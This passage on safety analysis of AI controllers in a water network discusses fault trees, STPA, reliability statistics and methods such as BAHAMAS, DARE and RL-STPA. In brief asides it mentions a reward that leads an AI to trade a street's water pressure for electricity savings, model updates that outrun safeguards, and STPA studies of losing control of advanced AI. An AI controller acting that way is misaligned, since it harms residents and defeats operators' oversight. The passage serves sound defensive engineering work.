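That leaves harmful commands from parts that are working. The NASA handbook's ground rules exclude human errors of commission, in which somebody takes an unforeseen action, because the analyst would have to consider an almost unlimited number of actions. A controller that sets pump speeds every five minutes issues about 105,000 commands a year, and whether each one is safe depends on the circumstances. Another ground rule excludes operation outside design conditions unless the analyst can justify including it. That is reasonable for a valve, but the analyst should routinely include such operation for a learned controller, because a heatwave hotter than any in its training data puts it outside its design conditions.

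### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026) that fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment have a more basic problem than a few ground rules, because they rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Engineers who look only for failures respond with more reliable parts and more barriers. But software does not wear out, and it usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Operators now mostly supervise automation, and they tend to make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state. She adds that attempts to extend the older methods to software have not succeeded in practice.

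Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When liquid rose too high in a connected vessel, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it until the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protection devices had all worked as designed.

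The Moerdijk accident is good evidence that a plant can explode without a safeguard failing. It is weaker evidence about hazard analysis methods, because Leveson analyzed it afterward, when the reaction was common knowledge. An STPA team working beforehand might have asked when closing the outlet would be unsafe, but the people it asked would have thought the reaction impossible. Leveson's paper compares STPA with HAZOP, which examines deviations from normal operation, so the comparison does not directly test fault trees.

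Defenders of fault trees can answer that the method is not limited to broken parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues made essentially this point in the NASA handbook, more than two decades before Leveson's paper. They allow human errors, software errors and any other relevant event in a tree, and they distinguish a failure from a fault. If a drawbridge opens because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, but the opening is still a fault and belongs in the tree. An analyst could draw Moerdijk the same way, with an AND gate joining "reactor produces gas" and "protection system closes the gas outlet".

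In *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark analyze a small test rig at Sandia National Laboratories, in which a pump sends water to a tank and a valve regulates the level, both under digital control. The top event was that the tank drains. An ordinary fault tree had 7 basic events. Adding harmful commands, such as an order to open the valve when it does not need to be open, expanded the tree to 30 events and 176 cut sets. According to the paper's table, 96 of these consist entirely of digital commands and only 12 entirely of hardware failures. (The text gives 120 for the digital ones, which does not fit the total.) The larger tree also showed that either of two devices, an operator's computer and a network switch, could drain the tank without any other fault.

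Fault trees can usefully include harmful commands, but the Sandia team found the commands with STPA before adding them to the tree. The team gave each command a placeholder probability of 1, which let the software sort the cut sets but could not produce a realistic frequency for the top event. Teikari describes a similar lack of probabilities in fault trees for software. Analysts use these trees to trace logic errors and leave out the numbers, reasoning that a program is either correct or incorrect and that its developers would fix any error they knew about. A learned controller can have a meaningful error rate because the situations it meets vary, but someone has to estimate that rate before it can go into a tree.

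Leveson is therefore too harsh if she means that the older methods cannot represent software at all. Her criticism is stronger when applied to finding hazards in advance. Almost anyone can draw a tree that contains an accident's causes after it happens, but the instruction to look for immediate causes does little to help an analyst foresee that a usually correct command could occasionally be disastrous.

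Another reply is to use dynamic fault trees, which engineers developed for computer systems with backup parts and which have extra gates for order and dependence. If the mechanical switch in the water zone breaks before the main pumps stop, the standby pump never starts, but if the switch breaks after the standby pump is running, it does no harm. An ordinary AND gate treats both cases alike, while a priority AND gate counts only the harmful order. If both parts fail at constant rates, the probability that the switch fails first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A switch that fails on average 0.1 times a year, paired with main pumps that fail 0.3 times a year, would fail first in a quarter of cases.

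A functional dependency gate forces other events to happen when a trigger event occurs. If the trigger were a false reading from the server, the software would mark the limiter as failed in every sequence where it matters. Stamatelatos and colleagues also use pairs of these gates for systems that depend on each other, such as a power supply that needs cooling and a cooling system that needs power, so the analyst does not have to cut the loop.

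These gates still represent only failures, including which comes first or causes another, so they leave out the gradual fall in pressure. The analyst needs a simulation of the pumps and pipes to find out how long the operator has to respond. The analyst will think to run it with a frozen reading only if someone has asked what the AI would do if its information were wrong.

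## Estimating how often an AI component will misbehave

The event tree for the water zone started from a stuck pressure reading, an equipment fault that a utility can count. The AI can also order a dangerous pump speed when every reading is right, for example if it forecasts ordinary demand on an evening when half the district is filling paddling pools. The fault tree needs a separate branch for this possibility, with a rate in unsafe orders per year. A placeholder like the one in the Sandia study is not enough, because a utility choosing between a new sensor and a second operator needs a realistic figure.

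### What failure records can supply

A relay's failure rate can be estimated by counting failures. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists about 24 relay failures in 974,417 demands in reactor protection systems, or one in 40,000. This rate is useful because relays of one type are nearly identical, wear out in similar ways and fail recognisably. A learned controller, by contrast, changes whenever the supplier retrains it, and a pump speed that is safe at three in the morning may be unsafe at seven. An unsafe order also leaves no broken part, so it may go unnoticed if customers happen to use little water that hour.

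The method is already hard to apply to ordinary software. The NRC study found 43 digital control failures in the reports that US nuclear plants made to the regulator from 2016 to 2023. Design and modelling errors caused 45 per cent of the software failures, and wrong logic or settings caused another 50 per cent, none of which is a form of wear. A broader industry database held 178 software-related events, 61.2 per cent of them with unknown causes. The yearly counts are also hard to turn into rates without knowing how many digital systems the plants had installed. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, still describe the reliability of these systems as difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited.

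### What a clean test period proves

Suppose the supplier runs a new model in the water zone for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and it gives no unsafe orders. The true rate could still be well above zero. If unsafe orders occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). The 95 per cent upper limit on λ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/N.

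For a 1,000-hour test, the upper limit is 0.003 unsafe orders an hour, or about 26 a year. The controller's true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

| Running time without an unsafe order | Upper limit, unsafe orders a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 26 |
| 3 months | 12 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 300 years | 0.01 |

A supplier with the same model in 100 zones could collect 300 zone-years in three calendar years if the model stayed unchanged, by pooling data as the nuclear industry does for its relays. This supplier retrains every three months, so each version gets only 25 zone-years, which gives a limit of 0.12 a year. With data from a single zone, the limit for each version cannot be lower than 12 a year. The utility could add up the hours of successive versions only if it already knew that each new version was no worse than the last.

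The formula also assumes that the test resembled normal operation. A six-week test in spring includes no heatwave, and if the model is weakest in hot weather, the analyst should count hot days rather than hours. After ten hot days without an unsafe order, the probability of one on the next hot day could still be as high as 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean hot days, or 60 years at five hot days a year. Pooling data across zones helps less than it seems to, because a heatwave reaches all the zones in a region on the same afternoon. Demand can also change. If a bottling plant opens in the zone, the clean hours collected before then come from a different set of customers.

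### A second model as a check

The utility might buy a second model and hold back any order on which the two disagree. The probability that both are wrong is the probability that the first is wrong multiplied by the probability that the second is wrong when the first is. Suppose each model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01 per cent. But two models trained on the same logs, with heatwaves missing, will probably be wrong on the same days. If the second is wrong in 30 per cent of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 of cases, or 0.3 per cent.

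That is 30 times the figure for independent errors. At one order every five minutes, both models would get about 315 orders a year wrong instead of about 11. The second model has cut the errors to roughly a third, though the utility may have bought it expecting a cut to a hundredth. The check would still catch some of the 315, because the two models can be wrong in different ways.

An analyst can measure the overlap for common errors. In 10,000 varied test cases the first model would make about 100 mistakes, and the analyst counts how many the second model also makes. For unsafe orders too rare to appear in a test, the analyst can only guess the overlap, and published data give little help. *An approach to modeling postulated software common cause failures* starts from the hypothesis that differently built programs can share defects because their developers made the same errors, but it concerns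 conventional software. The NRC study reports a lack of data on common-cause failure in nuclear digital control. One older analysis it reviews tried shares of 1, 10 and 20 per cent to see how much the result changed.

### Working without a record

A conventional limiter can make the AI's error rate matter much less. When the pressure readings are correct, the failure probabilities from the first event tree apply: 0.01 for the limiter, 0.1 for the operator and 0.02 for the standby pump. If these failures are independent, each unsafe order leads to the hazard with probability 0.00002. Even at 26 unsafe orders a year, the hazard would occur about 0.0005 times a year, about half the utility's target of 0.001. The target would allow 50 unsafe orders a year on this branch, so the six-week test is good enough. Without the limiter, it would allow only one every two years, and the supplier would need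 six years without an unsafe order to support that rate.

This argument does not cover the stuck reading, which defeats both the AI and the limiter. It is also limited because most of the limiter's 0.01 comes from a wrongly set band, which stays wrong until someone finds it. In a zone with such a band, every unsafe order gets through, and at 26 such orders a year the hazard would occur about once in 19 years. A utility that relies on the limiter in this way should test it after every change of settings.

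Simulation can provide more hot days than real operation does. If the model controls a simulated zone through 3,000 hot days without an unsafe order, the upper limit on the chance of an unsafe order is 0.1 per cent per hot day, or 0.005 a year at five hot days a year. This limit applies only to the simulated zone. If the simulated customers water their gardens less than real customers do, the 3,000 days are weak evidence about the real zone, and running 30,000 days in the same simulator would not help.

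Bayesian estimation combines the test result with the analyst's initial belief. A convenient way to describe that belief is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/b unsafe orders a year. After T years without an unsafe order, the mean falls to 1/(b + T), so the initial belief has the same weight as b years without an unsafe order. After the six-week test, an analyst who initially expected one unsafe order a year would estimate 0.90 a year, while one who expected one in 100 years would estimate 0.01. The test barely changes either estimate, and a report that gave only the second would look far more certain than it should. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* discusses how to choose the initial belief for software, and acknowledges that critics have challenged the accuracy of software reliability models in general.

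Expert judgement works better when the question is easy. An engineer who has watched a controller for a season could probably say whether it gives fewer than 50 unsafe orders a year, but few engineers could say whether it gives 0.01 or 0.001. The branch with the limiter requires only the easier judgement. Analysts should therefore work out which values would change the decision before they ask anyone for an estimate.

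### How BAHAMAS estimates software failure

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, developed BAHAMAS (Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software) for software with little test or operating data. The laboratory's *Introduction* to the tool assumes that human mistakes during development leave defects in the program, which operating conditions later activate. BAHAMAS therefore estimates how often developers make mistakes and how many of the resulting defects their reviewers miss.

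*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version in five steps.

1. The analyst takes one software failure from a hazard analysis, such as a missing shutdown signal.
2. The analyst lists the development tasks in six stages, from concept to installation and maintenance.
3. The analyst assigns each task a human error probability.
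4. The analyst records how many times reviewers checked each task, and what share of the relevant kinds of check they covered.
5. The tool calculates which types of defect are likely to remain and converts them into probabilities for four kinds of unsafe control action, such as a command at the wrong time.

The human error probabilities come from THERP, a handbook method used for decades to estimate human error in nuclear plants. THERP has no guidance on writing code or technical documents, so Shorthill and colleagues use its default of 0.003 for leaving something out and the same figure for getting something wrong. This in effect assumes that a programmer errs about as often as the handbook's generic worker.

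To account for reviews, BAHAMAS multiplies the expected share of each type of defect by e^(−4CR), where C is the share of checks covered and R is the average number of reviews. One complete review leaves 1.8 per cent of the defects and two leave 0.03 per cent. Under this formula, the second review reduces the remaining defects 55-fold, as the first did, although a colleague may well miss the same subtle mistake as the first reviewer. Shorthill and colleagues concede that another formula might be better and that their results do not reflect this uncertainty. If nobody has counted the reviews, experts estimate the number.

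The last step uses defect records from earlier software projects. According to the laboratory's *Software Failure Modes*, about 52 per cent of timing defects lead to a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order. For two of the eight defect types, the table gives each kind of unsafe action a probability of 0.25, plus or minus 0.25, which provides no information about which kind is more likely. The calculation also assumes that operation will activate every remaining defect.

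Bao, Shorthill and Zhang (2020), in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, used an earlier, six-step version of the method to estimate the probability that the software in a digital reactor shutdown system fails to send its signal when needed. They started from a worldwide record of nuclear safety software, which showed no failures in 4,457 demands. That record alone supports an upper limit of about 0.00067 failures per demand. Combining it with an assumed starting distribution gave a mean of 0.000204.

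The team then adjusted this figure for the quality of the particular program's development by comparing its probability of containing a fault (0.00943) with that of typical software (0.0103), which gave 0.000187. The human-error analysis, the most original part of the method, changed the result by only about 8 per cent. The result otherwise depended almost entirely on the clean record and the starting distribution. The team assigned 5 per cent of the total to common-cause failures, which gave 0.0000093.

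Bao and colleagues wrote that their results fit well with the strictest level of an international safety standard, IEC 61508. This fit is weak support for the results because they had used the same level, a failure probability of one in 10,000 or less, to decide where their starting distribution should peak, and their total is nearly twice that limit. They did not compare the estimate with a system's later operating record, and they acknowledge that the method falls short on verification and uncertainty. The five-step method of 2024 does not include the record of 4,457 demands, so the newer estimates depend even more on the assumed error rates and the review formula.

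BAHAMAS could reasonably help the water utility with the limiter's software or the code that passes readings to the AI. It fits the learned model badly because none of its eight defect types covers training data, and a model trained without heatwave data may fail in a heatwave without containing any programming mistake. A failure probability of 0.000187 per demand is a small risk for a reactor shutdown system, which rarely has to act. But the water-zone AI gives about 105,000 orders a year, so the same probability per order would mean about 20 failures a year.

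### A reliability score for a learned model

Shorthill and colleagues also tested Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), a method made for learned models. DARE assumes that a model is reliable mainly in situations similar to its training data, so it scores each prediction by that similarity. It finds a few training examples near the current situation and gives each a closeness value between 0 and 1, which is lower for more distant examples. The score is the average of these values multiplied by the model's accuracy in training. If the score is below a threshold, control can pass to a conventional system.

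The test used a neural network, trained on 125 simulated accidents, that estimates the peak fuel temperature in a simulated research reactor after a coolant pump slows down. The team counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 10°C of the simulated value, and set the acceptance threshold at 0.5, which they call arbitrary. On 255 new accidents similar to the training set, about 16 per cent of the network's 510,000 predictions were wrong. DARE rejected all of the wrong predictions and 10.8 per cent of the correct ones.

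None of the 383,643 accepted predictions was wrong. If each were an independent trial, the zero-failure bound would put the rate of wrong acceptances below one in 100,000. But the predictions within an accident are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical. Counting the 255 accidents as the trials instead gives a limit of about 1.2 per cent per accident, which applies only to accidents like those in the simulator.

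DARE had more difficulty with unfamiliar conditions. It rejected 46 per cent of the correct predictions on a set of accidents with cooler fuel. The published tables conflict for hotter fuel, the closest parallel to a heatwave. One lists no wrong predictions by the network and another lists 108,590. The team did not test DARE on an operating reactor. DARE's score, which the team calls an "instantaneous success rate", measures resemblance, and nobody has shown that predictions scoring 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

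In the water zone, a check like this could hand the pumps over to a fixed timetable on the first day hotter than any in the training data. It might miss the frozen server, because 5 bar is an ordinary reading. A check that also included pump speed could detect the fault, because 5 bar at such a low speed is unlike anything in the logs. The utility could count the handovers within weeks, which it cannot do for unsafe orders. The handovers need their own branch in the tree, because the safety of each one depends on whether the timetable is safe for that day.

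## Carrying out STPA on a learned controller

Before a utility can estimate how often its AI gives unsafe orders, it must work out which orders are unsafe and in what circumstances. For example, slowing the pumps at ten in the evening saves electricity on nearly every night, but it could leave a fire crew short of water during a house fire. STPA is a procedure for finding such circumstances, and the analyst can start it without an accident or a failure record.

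Leveson and Thomas divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Examine each command in the drawing for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are the circumstances in which giving or not giving the command leads to a hazard.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why each UCA would occur or why a safe command would have no effect.

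The water utility has already taken the first two steps. Its two hazards are low pressure and high pressure, and its control structure contains eleven commands, from the managers' staffing decisions to the mechanical switch's signal to start the standby pump. The other two steps examine those commands.

### Four ways to get one command wrong

For each command, the analyst checks whether it could be missing, wrong, mistimed, stopped too soon or applied too long. If the command includes an amount, such as a pump speed, the analyst also checks whether the amount could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. The table applies these questions to the AI's command "lower pump speed".

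| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI does not lower the speed when a large customer stops drawing water at night | High pressure |
| Given | The AI lowers the speed while a fire crew is drawing water from hydrants | Low pressure |
| Given, by too much | The AI lowers the speed in one large step while water use is near its daily peak | Low pressure |
| Too early | The AI lowers the speed before the evening peak has passed | Low pressure |
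| Too late | The AI lowers the speed several minutes after a fire crew has closed its hydrants | High pressure |
| Applied too long | The AI goes on lowering the speed after the true pressure has reached its target | Low pressure |
| Stopped too soon | The AI stops lowering the speed while the pressure could still burst a main | High pressure |

Each entry names the controller, the kind of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. Beginners most often get the circumstances wrong. Leveson and Thomas want this part to give the true state of the system. "The AI lowers the speed and residents lose their water" gives a result instead, so an engineer can't learn from it when the AI should not lower the speed. "The AI lowers the speed because its reading is frozen" gives a cause, which doesn't belong here or among the hazards. The frozen telemetry server therefore doesn't get its own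 row. It is one reason the AI might keep lowering the speed, and the analyst will find it in the fourth step.

Strictly, only commands that last for some time can stop too soon or go on too long. A single order to the pumps takes effect at once, so the analyst treats a series of reductions as one continuous command. If the analyst judged them separately, each small reduction in the frozen-server example would look harmless.

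Leveson and Thomas would keep these entries even if the limiter would block most of the orders, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation. The first row shows why. Suppose a bottling plant shuts its valve at eleven at night and the AI repeats its old speed. The limiter rejects the order because the pressure would rise above 6 bar. But the last speed it accepted is the same one, and it cannot issue a new speed itself, so the pressure keeps rising.

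### Why the AI slows the pumps during a fire

As an example of the second row, suppose a house catches fire in the zone's highest street, 12 metres above the pump house. All the pressure sensors are in the lower streets, at about the same height as the pump house, and they show 4.8 bar. Water pressure drops by about 0.1 bar for every metre of height, so the top street has about 3.6 bar.

At 21:58 the fire crew opens one hydrant, and the measured pressure dips to 4.5 bar. The AI's forecast, learned from ordinary evenings, shows water use falling steeply after 22:00. On those evenings, a dip of this size soon passes. At 22:00 the AI lowers the pump speed. The limiter calculates that the pressure will settle at 4.2 bar and accepts the order.

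Two minutes later the crew opens two more hydrants, and the measured pressure drops to 2.6 bar. As in the earlier hydrant example, the AI tries to recover in small steps, and the limiter rejects the first one because it would reach only 2.8 bar. No part has failed, but the top street is down to about 1.4 bar, below the safe minimum. The standby pump stays off because its switch, down in the pump house, starts it only at 2 bar.

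The analyst looks for the reasons in four places: the controller, its feedback, the path of its commands and the process it controls.

A controller may give an unsafe command because part of it breaks, its rules for choosing commands are poor, another controller gives it a bad instruction, or its model of the process is wrong. Here the model is wrong, since the forecast shows water use falling while real use is rising. The rules are also poor, because they let the forecast outweigh a drop in measured pressure.

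The AI gets little feedback. The operator records the fire crew's phone call on a whiteboard, but the information doesn't reach the AI, and no sensor covers the top street. A flow meter at the pump house would show water leaving much faster than the forecast predicts, but the AI receives only pressure readings.

Analysts can easily skip the command path, because by this point the AI is giving the right order. But the limiter rejects the order to speed up the pumps and sends the AI no notice of the rejection. Leveson and Thomas warn that designers commonly build controllers on the assumption that earlier commands took effect. An AI built that way would treat the pumps as already speeding up, and might wait for the pressure to recover.

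Even if an order reaches the pumps, conditions in the controlled process may keep the pressure too low. A technician may have left a valve half closed after a repair, or three hydrants may draw more water than the main pumps can deliver at full speed. To prevent low pressure in the second case, the utility and the fire service would have to agree on how many hydrants a crew may open, or the standby pump would have to start as soon as the crew calls.

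Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list causes one at a time instead of joining them into a scenario. On such a list, the AI's order at ten o'clock would look trivial, because it lowered the pressure by only 0.3 bar. But without that order, the measured pressure would have dropped to about 2.9 bar rather than 2.6. The top street would have kept 1.7 bar, and the limiter would have accepted the first step up, to 3.1 bar.

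### Turning the findings into requirements

The analyst can invert each UCA to get a constraint on the controller. In the fire example, the constraint is that the AI must not lower the pump speed while a crew is drawing water. Nobody could enforce this constraint on the present AI, because it has no input that shows when a crew is drawing water. The loss scenarios show what the utility has to add.

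| Cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast outweighs signs of a fire | The AI must not lower the speed while the flow from the pump house is more than 15 per cent above the forecast | In simulation, open one, two and three hydrants at every hour of the day |
| No sensor covers the top street | The AI, the limiter and the operator must receive the pressure there | Open a hydrant in that street and compare the reading with a hand gauge |
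| The limiter blocks a gradual recovery | The limiter must accept any order that brings the pressure closer to its band | Give it a reading of 2.6 bar and an order that would produce 2.8 |
| Nobody learns of a rejected order | The limiter must report each rejection to the AI and the operator within ten seconds | Send an order that it should reject and time the message |
| The crew's call reaches only the operator | The operator must be able to set a high pump speed within one minute of the call | Stage a call while she is dealing with a burst main in another zone |

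The figures are invented, and in practice an engineer would take real ones from a simulation of the pipes. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined) for such values in their examples. STPA can show that the AI needs a flow limit, but not whether that limit should be 15 or 30 per cent.

New requirements can create new hazards, so the analyst repeats the third step on the revised design. For example, if the new flow meter stuck at a high value, the first requirement would keep the AI from slowing the pumps at any time that night, and the pressure could burst a main. The analyst also records which UCA and hazard each requirement came from, so that a manager who wants to save money years later by removing the sensor in the top street can look up why it is there.

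### Causes that a learned controller adds

The handbook's questions about the controller's rules work best when someone has written the rules down. For a learned controller, the analyst also has to ask about the data and training.

The data may contain too few examples of the circumstances in the UCA table. Three years of operation give about 315,000 five-minute records. If the zone had four two-hour fires in that time, only 96 of those records cover them. A model that handled all 96 badly could still score 99.97 per cent overall. The utility should therefore ask the supplier how many training examples it has for each row of the table, and test the model on each row separately.

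The reward may leave out a safety limit. Suppose the supplier's training rewards the AI for saving electricity and for keeping the average of twenty pressure sensors near 4.8 bar. If one sensor drops to 1.4 bar, the average falls by only 0.17 bar, and the AI may gain more reward from saving electricity than it loses from leaving a street almost dry. The supplier can add a penalty for low pressure at any single sensor. But a penalty only discourages a breach, so the utility also needs a separate device to enforce the limit.

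Unfamiliar conditions are hard to list because they can combine. A model's training data may include fires, heatwaves and closed mains, but no fire during a heatwave with a main closed for repair. Ten unusual conditions make 45 pairs, and most utilities will have records of only a few. The UCA table helps the analyst decide which pairs to simulate first. A fire and a closed main both reduce pressure in the same streets, so that pair is worth simulating before a fire and a frozen flow meter in another district.

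The forecast may also come without any measure of its uncertainty. If the AI receives only a single number, it cannot tell from that number whether the evening is ordinary or unlike any in the logs. In STPA this is missing feedback, and the utility can ask the supplier for a range. Actual water use should then fall inside a 90 per cent range on about nine evenings in ten. The range can pass this check over a whole year even if it is wrong on every evening with a fire, so the analyst should repeat the check using only evenings with rare conditions.

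Silent changes after an update are easier to handle if the drawing includes the supplier as a controller. "Deliver a new model version" is then a command that can be unsafe in much the same ways as any other. The supplier might not deliver a new version after a housing estate opens, might deliver one that is worse at handling fires, or might deliver one before the simulation tests are complete. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, found a similar UCA in a much less dangerous system, an app that recommends walking trails. The app's data scientists could upgrade the underlying language model without a thorough analysis.

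An update can also give the controller abilities that its safeguards don't cover. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI models and includes this mismatch between safeguards and the deployed model's abilities among its eight hazards. It would occur in the water zone if a new version could also open the valve to a neighbouring zone. The limiter checks only pump speeds, so it would not stop a bad valve command.

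### How researchers have adapted the method

Some researchers consider the ordinary procedure too coarse for learned systems. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed earlier extensions and proposed their own, DeepSTPA, which they demonstrated on automatic emergency braking in cars. DeepSTPA extends the control loops to the model's whole life, starting with the data, and describes the model's functions layer by layer to find root causes. A water utility could extend its control loops straight away by adding the supplier's data collection and training to the diagram. The layer-by-layer description requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse, and an engineer who can tell what each layer does.

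In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a controller can turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, and engineers cannot identify a part of it that handles a single function, such as avoiding trees. The team therefore replaces the usual drawing with a division of the task into phases. The analyst identifies the phases using their order in time, expert knowledge and patterns in the network's internal activity. The controller still learns the whole task at once, but the team tests each phase separately.

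Experiments then replace much of the reasoning about loss scenarios. The team tests the controller in a simulator under combinations of sensor noise, delays, wind, fog and other disturbances, and records the conditions in which it starts to act unsafely. The team uses the findings to change the training, for example by adding a penalty or more practice in strong wind, and repeats the analysis on the retrained controller.

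The case study was a simulated drone that delivers a parcel in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the parcel within 0.5 metres of its target. The team trained it for 20 million steps. They divided its task into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but published results only for obstacle avoidance. In sets of 20 flights past a single tree, the drone succeeded every time in still air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. It succeeded in 95 per cent of flights at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With a cluster of three trees in still air, it succeeded in 90 per cent of flights. The team attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

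The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. The team also counted every flight in still air as a success, including flights in which the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, even though flying too close to obstacles is the first hazard on the team's list.

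In response, the team added a penalty for flying too close and 3 million training steps at each wind level, but left the results for future work. The study therefore doesn't show whether the cycle of analysis and retraining makes a controller safer. The team also acknowledges that its tests may miss rare cases and that the simulator may differ from the real world.

A water utility could still use the tests. A simulation with one to three open hydrants at every hour would probably reveal that the AI slows the pumps during a fire. It would not reveal that the limiter blocks the recovery unless the simulation included the limiter. The utility should therefore keep the ordinary control structure and add the experiments to it.

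*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) extends STPA with a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which keeps all four steps. In the first step, PHASE adds poor performance and social harms, such as loss of privacy, to the usual losses. It also draws boundaries around the work of collecting data, building the model and using it, because developers control that work but not what the model learns.

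PHASE lets the same AI component have different roles in the control structure depending on the setting. One of its case studies is a Dutch system that warns physicians of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. If physicians may ignore the warning, the system only informs them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the system in effect controls part of their work. The same is true of an AI at a water utility that tells its operators to accept every recommendation, even if the contract calls the AI advisory.

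The third step needed little modification. In the fourth, PHASE adds scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than its safeguards. Leveson and Thomas already ask whether a controller's rules could become inadequate over time, so Rismani and colleagues go too far in describing this class of scenarios as unique to AI. The scenarios are still a useful prompt, because an analyst has far more reason to ask this about a controller that changes every three months.

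The other two case studies were an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning and a tool that generates images for film storyboards. The analysis of the image tool found 47 UCAs: 22 in preparing the data, 16 in combining the models and 9 in using the product. Many of the 22 involved one team sending its requirements to another too late or not at all. The same could easily happen in the water zone. Readings from evenings with fires look like errors, and the supplier's cleaning software may delete them if the utility doesn't say in time that it wants to keep them.

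Rismani and colleagues tried an early version of PHASE with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems. They also presented it at workshops and tutorials, including one at Stanford, and used the feedback to refine it. They write that the pilot helped them validate the guideline, but their main text gives no scores for the students' work and no comparison with people who used the original handbook. The lead author carried out all three case studies, and the co-authors reviewed them. The case studies are reasonable evidence that a trained researcher can apply PHASE to quite different systems. We don't yet know whether it would help a utility's engineer find more hazards.

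*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also use STPA to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. The case studies behind all these adaptations come from drones, cars, medicine, image generation and general-purpose AI, not from electricity grids, water networks, railways or nuclear plants, so a utility that adopts one is relying on an analogy between its own system and those fields.

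### Costs and limits

STPA produces a lot of documentation. The water zone's eleven commands and four kinds of error give 44 cells. With two UCAs in each cell and three loss scenarios for each UCA, the analyst would have 264 scenarios for one set of pumps. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of entries can grow exponentially, and that analysts commonly keep them in Word or Excel.

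Leveson and Thomas reply that starting with a coarse drawing keeps the number down. They also claim that STPA has taken much less time than older methods, but give no figures. Others want to automate part of the work. For their trail app, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a large language model, to list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50, and the team designed safeguards for three of them.

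Automation makes hazard lists quick to produce, but someone still has to decide which entries matter. Even a long list may omit important hazards. For a water utility, a language model would be most useful for reviewing the team's analysis and suggesting circumstances the team has not considered.

STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the fire scenario and a far less likely one look equally important in the results. Leveson and Thomas defend this, arguing that nobody can know the probability of a hazard early in a design, or even later if the system depends heavily on software. In their experience, engineers have dismissed hazards with plausible causes as "marginal" or extremely unlikely.

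That is a good argument against inventing a probability for the AI's next unsafe order, but it doesn't justify ignoring the figures that do exist. The fire service knows how often it opens hydrants in the zone, and the utility knows how often its technicians leave valves in the wrong position. A manager who can afford only one improvement this year needs those figures, even if there are none for the rest of the scenario.

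The results also depend on the drawing and on the people who use it. The water zone's control structure doesn't show that one street is 12 metres above the others, so the team would find the fire scenario only if somebody in the room knew the hill. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and that a careless analyst can leave out the social parts of a system. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. This should help if the analysts also make their own drawings, because two analysts who start from the same drawing will tend to miss the same things.

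Finally, the procedure has no rule for when to stop. Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but this covers only the ways a command can be wrong, not the unlimited circumstances in which it can be wrong. PHASE gives rules of thumb, such as four to six losses, two to six hazards and two to five loss scenarios for each UCA. These help a team plan its time, but a team could meet all of them and still fail to identify the fire.

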